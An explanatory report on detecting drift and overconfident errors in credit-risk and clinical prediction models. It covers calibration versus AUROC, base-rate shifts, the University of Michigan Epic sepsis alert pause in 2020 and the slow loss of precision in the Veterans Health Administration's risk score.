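# Detecting drift and confident error in AI models used for credit and clinical decisions

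## What drift and confident error are, and how they are measured

Banks and hospitals use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to stop paying or a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Engineers fit such a model to past cases with known outcomes, then run it on new cases whose outcomes aren't known yet. Drift is any later change in the model's inputs, outputs or accuracy. A confident error is a wrong output that the model gives a high probability or states without any sign of doubt. Drift can produce confident errors, but either can occur without the other.

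### From a score to a decision

A credit model uses facts from an application and a credit file, such as income, debts and missed payments, to produce a probability of default or a score that stands in for one. Default has to be defined with a time limit. For example, FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, tracks borrowers who fall 90 or more days behind within 12 months. A clinical model uses age, pulse, laboratory results or the pixels of a scan to estimate the probability of a diagnosis or death. Language models produce text, usually with a confidence figure only when prompted for one.

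Hospitals and lenders turn a model's predicted probability into a decision by setting a threshold. A hospital picks the level of risk above which the software alerts a nurse, and a lender picks the level above which it refuses a loan or charges more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, notes in *Credit score transitions during the COVID-19 pandemic* that many lenders sort applicants into score tiers and set the terms of credit by tier. These lenders are in effect using several thresholds.

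The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Setting the threshold for advanced surgery at 10% means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, the model flagged 578 at that threshold, 414 with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones. It missed the other 20 cancers.

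Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurs, here 414 of 578, or 72%. A nurse deciding whether to run to a bedside cares about the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs. Suppose a sepsis model flags 80% of patients who have sepsis and 10% of those who do not. On a ward of 1,000 patients with a base rate of 10%, it produces 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, a positive predictive value of 47%. If the base rate is 2%, the same model produces 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and its positive predictive value drops to 14%.

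### Three ways the data can move

Here x stands for the inputs and y for the outcome. P(x) is the distribution of the inputs, or how common each kind of applicant or patient is. P(y) is the base rate of the outcome. P(y|x) is the probability of the outcome for someone with inputs x, which the model estimates. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) both classify drift by which of these three distributions changes.

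Input drift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic. In credit, the pandemic caused a large shift in inputs when payment pauses and cash transfers lifted many Americans' credit scores. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024), found that the share of borrowers with subprime scores (below 620 on the Equifax scale) fell from about 23% to 18%. Any model that used this score as an input then received a different mix of values. Input drift alone may do little harm, but it can expose a model to inputs for which it had few training cases.

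A base-rate change is a change in P(y) while P(x|y), the way cases with and without the outcome look, stays the same. Dolin and colleagues give the clinical example of flu, which becomes more common in season but has the same symptoms. For credit, *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) compares loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. In its data, 15.6% of loans made in 2013 defaulted, compared with 23.3% of loans made in 2016. The dataset leaves out loans that were still unresolved, which may distort the later years more, so the rise does not prove that borrowers had become riskier.

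Bayes' rule shows what a pure base-rate change does to each person's risk:

odds of y given x = [P(y) / (1 − P(y))] × [P(x|y) / P(x|not y)]

The second bracket stays fixed, so every patient's odds change by the same factor. Guan and colleagues imagine a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and moved to one where 20% do. The odds of sepsis rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so a patient to whom the model assigns a 30% risk should now be at 49%. Adding one constant to the model's log-odds formula corrects the error for every patient. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on heart complications in Kawasaki disease (an inflammation of the blood vessels), applies this correction after finding the complication in 2.4% of patients in one Chinese city and 9.7% in another.

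Concept drift is a change in P(y|x). In its pure form, P(x) stays the same, but the same inputs now imply a different risk. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for studying such changes, gives the changing definition of sepsis as an example. Doctors moved from the SIRS criteria, which count signs of inflammation such as fever and a fast pulse, to the SOFA score, which grades organ failure. An infected patient with a fever, a fast pulse and healthy organs can count as a sepsis case under the old definition but not under the new one. In credit, the US credit bureau TransUnion found that people who took out personal loans in late 2021 after a recent rise in their credit score fell behind about as often as pre-pandemic borrowers with scores 25 points lower, according to Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study*.

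The pure forms of drift are mostly useful for teaching. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) holds that in healthcare, P(x) and P(y|x) change together more often than not, and the pandemic's effect on credit fits that pattern. Driscoll and colleagues found that 15.2% of subprime car-loan balances were delinquent in late 2023. When they recalculated the figure using each borrower's 2019 score, it was 10.4%. The delinquency rate across all borrowers was 3.5% in both calculations. Much of the apparent deterioration came from people moving between score bands, which changed what a subprime score meant.

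A supplier can also change the model while the cases stay the same. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, given the same radiology exam questions some months apart, chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of these differences may be due to randomness in the model's output.

### Ranking and calibration

The most common measure of a risk model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

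Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among people given a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should have the outcome. The crudest check divides the number of observed events by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of its probabilities.

The table below uses invented data to show how much the two can differ. Ten patients arrive in the first year, and ten more with the same set of scores arrive in the second.

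| Case | Model's probability | Outcome in year 1 | Outcome in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | yes | yes |
| B | 55% | yes | yes |
| C | 20% | no | yes |
| D | 15% | no | yes |
| E | 10% | no | no |
| F | 8% | no | no |
| G | 6% | no | no |
| H | 5% | no | no |
| I | 4% | no | no |
| J | 2% | no | no |
| Total | 2.0 expected | 2 observed | 4 observed |

If each patient who had the outcome is paired with each who did not, the model orders all 16 pairs correctly in year 1 and all 24 in year 2, so its AUROC is 1 in both years. But its predicted probabilities still add up to two events in year 2, when four happened. With an alert threshold of 30%, the model flags A and B each year, so its sensitivity falls from 100% to 50% while its positive predictive value stays at 100%. A threshold of 12% would have caught all four events, because the model still ranks those patients above the others,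 but the hospital has no reason to change the threshold until somebody counts outcomes.

Real data show the same pattern in milder form. Shoeibi and colleagues trained three kinds of model on LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The AUROC was slightly higher on the 2016 loans (0.62 to 0.66) than on held-out loans from 2013 (0.61 to 0.65), so a lender monitoring only the AUROC would have seen nothing wrong. But predicted and observed default rates differed by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adjusting the predictions by a single constant removed between 64% and 93% of that gap, but the researchers calculated the constant from the 2016 default rate, which no lender had in 2016.

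How to repair a model depends on whether only the overall level of risk has changed. Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, fitted a model on earlier admissions to Polish intensive care units and tested it on the latest fifth. The AUROC held at 0.795. The model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, and 40.5% did. The relative weights of its predictors still fitted, so lowering all the predicted risks together would correct most of the error. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports that a thyroid cancer model had an AUROC near 0.90 at a new site, but only 61% as many events occurred as predicted. The predicted probabilities were also far too spread out towards 0 and 100%, which no single constant can correct.

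FICO says its score ranks borrowers and was never meant as a fixed estimate of risk. The company acknowledges that the odds of repayment at a given score rose early in the pandemic and later fell back, but says the ranking held throughout. That is a fair description of what a ranking score can do, but lenders' prices and cut-offs depend on the actual level of risk, so lenders have to detect such changes themselves.

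### Confident error

Counting confident errors requires a confidence cut-off. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) set it at 80% and measure the share of all answers that are wrong and have a confidence above that level. They gave five language models, none among the strongest now available, 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. GPT-5 got 83% right with an average confidence of 81%, and 3.4% of its answers were confident errors. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 50% right with an average confidence of 99%, so nearly all its mistakes were confident errors.

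The researchers then deleted the correct option from each question and put "insufficient information" in its place. GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and its confident errors rose to 18.6%. The best of the five, GPT-4o, chose it 38% of the time. The test is somewhat artificial because the questions lacked their correct answer rather than clinical detail, but a model that confidently picks a wrong diagnosis from a faulty list is still a hazard.

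A model can be confidently wrong without any drift, even on its first day in a hospital. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two image models on one public collection of chest X-rays and tested them on another from a different hospital system. The AUROC fell by 7 to 13 points, and average confidence on the wrong answers was between 70% and 83%. Heat maps showing which image regions influenced one model's output suggest a reason. In 15 of 18 confident and correct detections of a collapsed lung, the model had relied on the upper right of the chest, where catheter injuries may have made the condition more common in the training data. It had relied on the same region in all eight confident false alarms. The explanation is plausible, but eight images are weak evidence.

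The same experiment tested the usual remedy, recalibrating on data from the original hospital. Both models had been slightly underconfident there, so recalibration moved their probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. On the second hospital's scans, this raised the confidence of wrong answers in all four combinations of model and disease and left overall calibration about the same.

Drift can also happen with no change in confidence. In the invented table, the average predicted probability is 20% in both years, but the number of events doubles. A hospital that tracked only its model's confidence would see no change.

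### Why the model's own probability is weak evidence on unfamiliar cases

Usually, nothing in a model's arithmetic lowers its confidence when a case is unlike anything in its training data. For example, an invented sepsis formula might set the log-odds at −3 plus half the patient's lactate level (a blood measurement), with no term for how unusual that level is. A lactate of 2.0 gives a risk of 12%, but if a clerk drops the decimal point and types 20, the calculated risk becomes 99.9%.

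*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a general version of this for a very common family of neural networks. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a straight-line function of the input. An input multiplied by ever larger numbers eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, and stays there. The class scores then grow at different rates, so the gap between them widens without limit and the probability of the leading class approaches 100%. No check that uses only the output can therefore identify these inputs. The theorem does not directly apply to scans, because pixel values have a maximum.

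*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested the idea on intensive care records. The researchers trained models to predict death in hospital, then multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most of the models became more certain as the value grew more implausible. The researchers also left whole groups of patients out of the training data, such as people with epilepsy or those admitted for planned procedures, and checked whether the models' uncertainty could later identify them. It almost never could, except for newborns, whose measurements differ most from everyone else's. Methods that modelled the inputs directly handled corrupted values better, which supports checking inputs separately rather than waiting for the model's confidence to drop.

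For language models the evidence is more mixed. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found in a preregistered study that confidence exceeds accuracy on average. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models gave nearly the same confidence rating to every case, so a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss the cases on which the dermatologists were unsure. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), however, describes a model that was mildly underconfident overall. The one exception was cases where signs of Alzheimer's disease and of depression conflicted, on which its accuracy was 44% and its average confidence was 73%, but there were only nine such trials. If the pattern is general, acceptable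 average calibration can hide poor calibration on the ambiguous cases for which a clinician might want a second opinion.

### Outcome delay and the four places where a problem can show

Measuring accuracy and calibration requires outcome labels, the recorded results against which staff check predictions. Outcome delay is the time between a prediction and when its label is recorded. A death in intensive care is recorded when the stay ends. A default within 12 months takes up to 12 months to appear, and the full losses on a group of loans take longer. The delay can also change. The CFPB's *Credit card delinquencies are higher than in 2019* reports that about 8% of cards opened in 2016 had become delinquent after some four years, while cards opened in 2021 reached that share in just over two. Some predictions never get a label, because a lender can't observe whether an applicant it refused would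 have defaulted.

An organisation needs more than one kind of check to detect problems early. Inputs can be checked the same day, without labels. Analysts compare them with inputs from a reference period, often using the population stability index, which sums how far the share of cases in each band has moved. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) treats a value above 0.25 as meaningful drift. This check can flag a harmless change in the mix of customers, and it misses concept drift when the inputs don't change.

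Outputs such as the average score, the number of alerts per day and the share of applicants approved are just as quick to check. A jump in alerts may mean a broken data feed or sicker patients on the ward, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the only direct way to measure whether the model is right. But outcomes arrive late, and Dolin and colleagues warn that an average can hide a decline in performance within one group of patients. Where outcomes are recorded steadily, control charts, which plot results in order and signal when they leave an expected range, can help detect a decline sooner.

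Staff reports are the fourth place to look. A nurse or loan officer can notice without any statistics that an output makes no sense, sometimes within hours. This works only if staff remain willing to disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against one's own judgement or the evidence, makes them less willing. Dolin and colleagues add that patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline.

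In the invented table, the inputs and outputs are identical in both years, so monitoring them would raise no alarm. The first sign of trouble would be that patients C and D fell ill without an alert, and the people caring for them would probably notice before the problem appeared in the hospital's statistics.

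## Nurses' reports of too many sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model's alerts because nurses had complained of too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. The number of alerts had risen, as the nurses reported, but it is still unclear whether the alerts had also become less accurate.

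### The model and the decision to pause it

The model was the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018 as part of its patient-record software. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds weighted inputs from the patient's record, including antibiotic orders, and converts the total into a risk. Each patient gets a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who heads the health system's Clinical Intelligence Committee, describes the score as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours.

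Michigan's operations committee set the wards' alert threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. If the score were a well-calibrated probability, a patient just at the threshold would have a 6% chance of sepsis, and the hospital would be accepting up to about 16 false alerts for each true one. The hospital expected some false alerts, and the nurses objected to the increase.

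Singh says nurses reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, reports that the hospital's clinical AI governing committee then took the model out of use. One of the letter's authors, presumably Singh, chaired that committee, so the nurses' complaint could quickly reach people able to act on it.

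The letter refers to decommissioning the model, but the alerts later came back. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Michigan used version 1 for live alerts until it introduced version 2 in late 2024.

### What the alert counts show

Singh and others then checked the nurses' complaint against alert counts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021). They collected scores from Michigan and three other health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case. The table gives some of the weekly figures, expressed per day.

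| Start of week, in days from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% in the week starting 21 days before the first case to 21% in the week starting 21 days after it. The number of patients fell by 35% over the same period because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. Patients who come in for planned operations tend to be less ill than other inpatients and set off fewer alerts. When they are absent, the share of inpatients with an alert rises, even if the model and the remaining patients are unchanged.

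Emptier wards can account for a rise from 9% to about 14% at most. That upper limit assumes that none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, so the same 953 daily alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients. If some of the missing patients would have had alerts, the figure would be lower. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day. Overall, the share of patients with alerts grew by a factor of 2.19, which is 1.53 for the smaller number of patients multiplied by 1.43 for the larger number of alerts. A nurse looking after the same number of patients as before would have seen the whole increase.

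A routine count of alerts could also have detected the problem. In the eight weeks before the first case, the hospitals averaged 921 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of 42 between weeks. A control chart with the common limit of three standard deviations would have signalled above 1,047 alerts a day. The count was just below that limit in the week starting on day 14 and well above it in the week starting on day 21, about when Michigan paused its alerts. A chart of the share of patients with an alert would have signalled two weeks earlier, when the share reached 10.6% against a limit of 10.3%.

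These limits benefit from hindsight and from pooling 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's counts would be noisier. Still, they suggest that the nurses reported the problem about as soon as a chart of daily alerts would have shown it, and later than a chart of the share would have.

### Whether the alerts were wrong

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. They write that the increase in alerts could have resulted from dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. They add that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are stretched, and that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection, so it may not suit COVID-19.

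In their letter, published four months earlier, Finlayson and colleagues are much firmer. They call the alerts spurious and blame changes in patients' demographic characteristics. They also write that the shift "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". The demographic change would be input drift, and the change in what a fever implies would be concept drift. Both are plausible for April 2020, when many feverish patients had a virus, but the letter gives no figures for either.

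Later evidence is mixed on whether the model became less accurate during the first wave of COVID-19. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Version 1 of the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. If that pattern also held over time, the model would have become less accurate in the first wave, when hospital patients were sicker on average. But Kamran and colleagues cite the same study as finding that the model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts.

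That result does not rule out a problem with the model, because the measure of separation depends only on how the model ranks patients. If COVID-19 added four points to the score of everyone who had it, the order among those patients would stay the same, but many more of them would cross the threshold of 6 without having sepsis. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare the positive predictive value of the alerts in the spring of 2020 with its value a few months earlier. Neither nurses' impressions nor a count of alerts is enough to calculate it.

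### What staff reports miss

Michigan researchers measured version 1's accuracy on patients from before the pandemic, but the results came out only in June 2021. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The AUROC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, was 0.63. MedCity News (2021) misreported this as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time.

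At Michigan's threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 cases of sepsis (67% of all cases). Sepsis was present in 843 of the flagged hospitalisations, a positive predictive value of 12%. Only 183 of these patients had not received antibiotics in time, and they were the ones an alert was most likely to help.

Epic responded that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and be appropriate for doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also miss more cases. The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise.

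Version 1 was missing two out of three sepsis cases before the pandemic, but it was switched off because of the volume of alerts. The validation excluded hospitalisations in which staff could have received alerts, so it is not evidence that nurses overlooked the missed cases. Still, there is good reason to expect missed cases to go unreported even when alerts are live.

Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first such order, the model flagged 20% of sepsis cases, and its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than random ranking. So in most cases staff were already acting on their own suspicion and would hardly notice a missing alert, whereas every false alert interrupts somebody.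 A nurse may remember one patient who fell ill without an alert, but can't tell from that whether the model misses one case in ten or two in three.

Staff are also more likely to notice a sudden change than a gradual one. A doubling of alerts within six weeks is hard to miss, but a slow rise in false positives, like the one that outcome records revealed in a Veterans Health Administration risk score, has no clear point at which staff would complain. Alert fatigue, in which staff pay less attention to alerts after receiving too many, makes changes even harder to notice, because a nurse who dismisses alerts unread is unlikely to see that they have changed. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure alert fatigue at Michigan, so it isn't known how many nurses had stopped responding before others complained.

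Staff reports do have the advantage of speed, because nobody has to wait for outcome labels. The nurses' complaint led to action within a month of the first COVID-19 admission, while the accuracy study appeared 20 months after its last patient was admitted. A hospital can calculate accuracy faster than a journal can publish it, but someone has to decide to run the calculation.

### A checklist for staff and committees

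Finlayson and colleagues use the Michigan case to argue for dividing the work between frontline clinicians and a governance committee. Their checklist has 14 questions about changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The table gives six of the questions, with examples from their *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*.

| Change | Example | Frontline staff should flag | The committee should |
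|---|---|---|---|
| Technology: new record software | A model predicting deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly after a change of data software | Variables that the update has mixed up, and models that behave differently afterwards | Check how each variable maps to the new system, then monitor inputs and outputs |
| Technology: new diagnosis codes | When US coding moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10, one in six diagnostic categories changed in frequency by more than 20% | New templates and recording habits that the IT department may miss | Make sure IT flags every change that feeds into a model |
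| Population and setting: a new kind of hospital | An arthritis model's AUROC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public one | Outputs that make less sense in the new setting | Consider running the model silently there first |
| Population and setting: a new disease or other shock | Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from web searches, missed the swine flu pandemic | Models that recent events may affect | Monitor performance and keep a channel open for reports |
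| Behaviour: new payment rules | Recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold after new US codes and payment groups came in | Models that depend on diagnosis codes | Monitor accuracy and calibration, and ask about coming changes in coding |
| Behaviour: reliance on the model | In some studies radiologists detected less disease when they used mammography software | Signs of bias in their own use of the model | Train staff and monitor over- and under-reliance |

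Many of the checklist's tasks for clinicians involve reporting changes in their own work, such as a new laboratory test or order form. Clinicians often know about these changes before enough patients have been affected for any statistic to show it. The committee's tasks depend more on data and outcome labels. Finlayson and colleagues also want committees to make reporting easy and to tell the person who raised a concern what happened as a result.

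Clinicians using the checklist are also supposed to flag models that systematically underpredict risk. This may be the hardest item for them to carry out, because a missing alert is rarely visible. The letter is expert advice and includes no test of whether staff who use the checklist catch more problems than staff who don't.

### Version 2 and silent running

Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single formula, and a hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

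Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found each site's score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Base rate of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
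| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

To reach the same sensitivity, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even without drift. Each site also needs its own baseline for monitoring. Michigan should expect a positive predictive value of 13% at this sensitivity, but in Oregon a value of 13% would mean that it had fallen by half.

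Michigan's results also leave out 30% of its sepsis cases. Those patients met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic advises against using the model's scores from that period. If those cases count as missed, version 2 caught about 42% of Michigan's cases rather than 60%.

While version 2 triggered the alerts, the hospitals kept version 1 in silent running, meaning it scored the same patients live without showing its output to staff. This let the study compare the two versions. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site, and a difference in patients can't explain the gap because both versions scored the same people.

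But the comparison may favour version 2, because staff could see only its alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis. A version 2 alert could therefore make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, and the alert would then be scored as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated version 2's accuracy, although sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

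Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, avoided this problem by running version 2 silently before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 encounters from March to August 2024. The weekly AUROC showed no drift, though five and a half months is a short test. Three standard definitions of sepsis gave 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A hospital that changed its definition partway through would therefore see apparent drift even if the model and patients stayed the same.

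A silent run can also help a hospital estimate the alert burden before nurses receive any alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used silent scores from 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they used only the peak score from each hospitalisation, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were about six false alerts for each true one. When they checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figures are closer to what staff would experience, but the hospitals had not tuned the model, and tuning might have improved the figures.

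Hospitals often deal with alert fatigue by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after one has fired. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. They say this happens because patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the mute then hides the later, correct alert. A hospital that judged the mute by the number of complaints would probably think it had worked.

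When a model runs silently, ward staff don't see its output and so can't report problems with it. Silent running is therefore only useful if someone compares the scores with outcomes. The data that Kamran and colleagues used include scores for adult hospitalisations up to December 2020, which means Michigan's software kept scoring patients after the alerts had stopped. During the pause, the committee could have compared those scores with sepsis diagnoses to judge when the alerts were accurate enough to turn back on.

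## A slow rise in false positives in the Veterans Health Administration's risk score

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans. Its software gives primary care patients a weekly Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which ranks them by their risk of hospitalization or death. Between 2016 and 2021, the share of top-ranked patients who were then hospitalized or died fell by about a fifth. Researchers measured the decline years later by comparing old scores with outcomes.

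### A percentile with a fixed quota

The VHA developed the score to help primary care teams find high-risk patients (Nelson, Chang and colleagues, 2019, *Using Predictive Analytics to Guide Patient Care and Research*). Six models predict death, hospital admission or either one, within 90 days or a year (Osborne, Veigulis and colleagues, 2020, *Automated EHR score to predict COVID-19 outcomes*). This section covers the model that predicts either event within 90 days. Like Michigan's first sepsis model, it is a logistic regression. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and recent use of care. The VHA fitted version 2.5 to records from 2016 and put it into use in January 2019.

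The software converts each patient's probability into a percentile from 0 to 99. A score of 90 or more puts a patient in the top tenth. *Two-year change in latent classes of comorbidity among high-risk Veterans* (Hutchins, Thorpe and colleagues, 2022) reports that VHA programmes for complex patients widely use this cut-off. It selects one patient in ten however ill or well the whole population is. Because this quota is fixed, the number of flags barely moves, whereas at Michigan a fixed threshold let the number of alerts rise until nurses complained.

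The risk that a given percentile represents can change. *Patient Characteristics Associated With Occurrence of Preoperative Goals-of-Care Conversations* equates a score of 80 with a 13.6% chance of admission and a 4.1% chance of death within a year. If admissions become rarer, those figures go out of date, but the doctor would still see a score of 80.

### What the outcome records showed

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, took the last score of each December from 2016 to 2020 and checked what happened to the patients over the next 90 days. They had 27.8 million scores from 7.2 million veterans. They recalculated every score with version 2.5's original coefficients, so the same formula applied to every year, even those before that version launched.

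The positive predictive value at the 90th percentile fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate, which is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flagged, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. The researchers multiplied that rise by the number of patients without the outcome in the final year and estimated 18,288 extra false positives, an increase of about 4% over what the old rate would have produced.

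The researchers found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Between the 2019 and 2020 scores, which they used to isolate the pandemic's effect, the positive predictive value fell from 15.7% to 14.3%. Neither comparison covers the largest change, which came between December 2018 and December 2019. The table uses the study's yearly figures, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Because of rounding, some values differ from the published ones by 0.1 points.

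| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Base rate over the next 90 days | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 48% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 48% | 14.2% |

The model's positive predictive value stayed flat for three years and then fell for two, so the rise in false positives looks slow only over the full five years. The value was still as high as it had ever been when the VHA launched the model, but it was nearly three points lower within a year.

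### How much the base rate explains

Positive predictive value depends on three quantities:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × base rate / share flagged

This gives 48.4% × 3.76% / 9.99% = 18.2% for 2016 and 47.8% × 2.97% / 9.99% = 14.2% for 2020. If sensitivity had stayed at 48.4%, the 2020 result would still have fallen to 14.4%, so the lower base rate accounts for 3.8 points of the 4.0-point drop.

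False positives rose because the quota kept flagging a tenth of all patients while fewer patients went into hospital or died. Even if the model had put every patient with one of these outcomes in the top tenth, its positive predictive value would have fallen from 37.6% in 2016 to 29.7% in 2020.

As with the LendingClub models, the AUROC was stable, meaning the model ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but its predicted probabilities became inaccurate. Overall accuracy was 89.87% in both 2016 and 2020. In December 2019, the predicted probabilities averaged 3.9%, about a quarter higher than the 3.13% of patients who had the outcome. Kolla and colleagues found that calibration was poor in the highest-risk groups, where it matters most for decisions.

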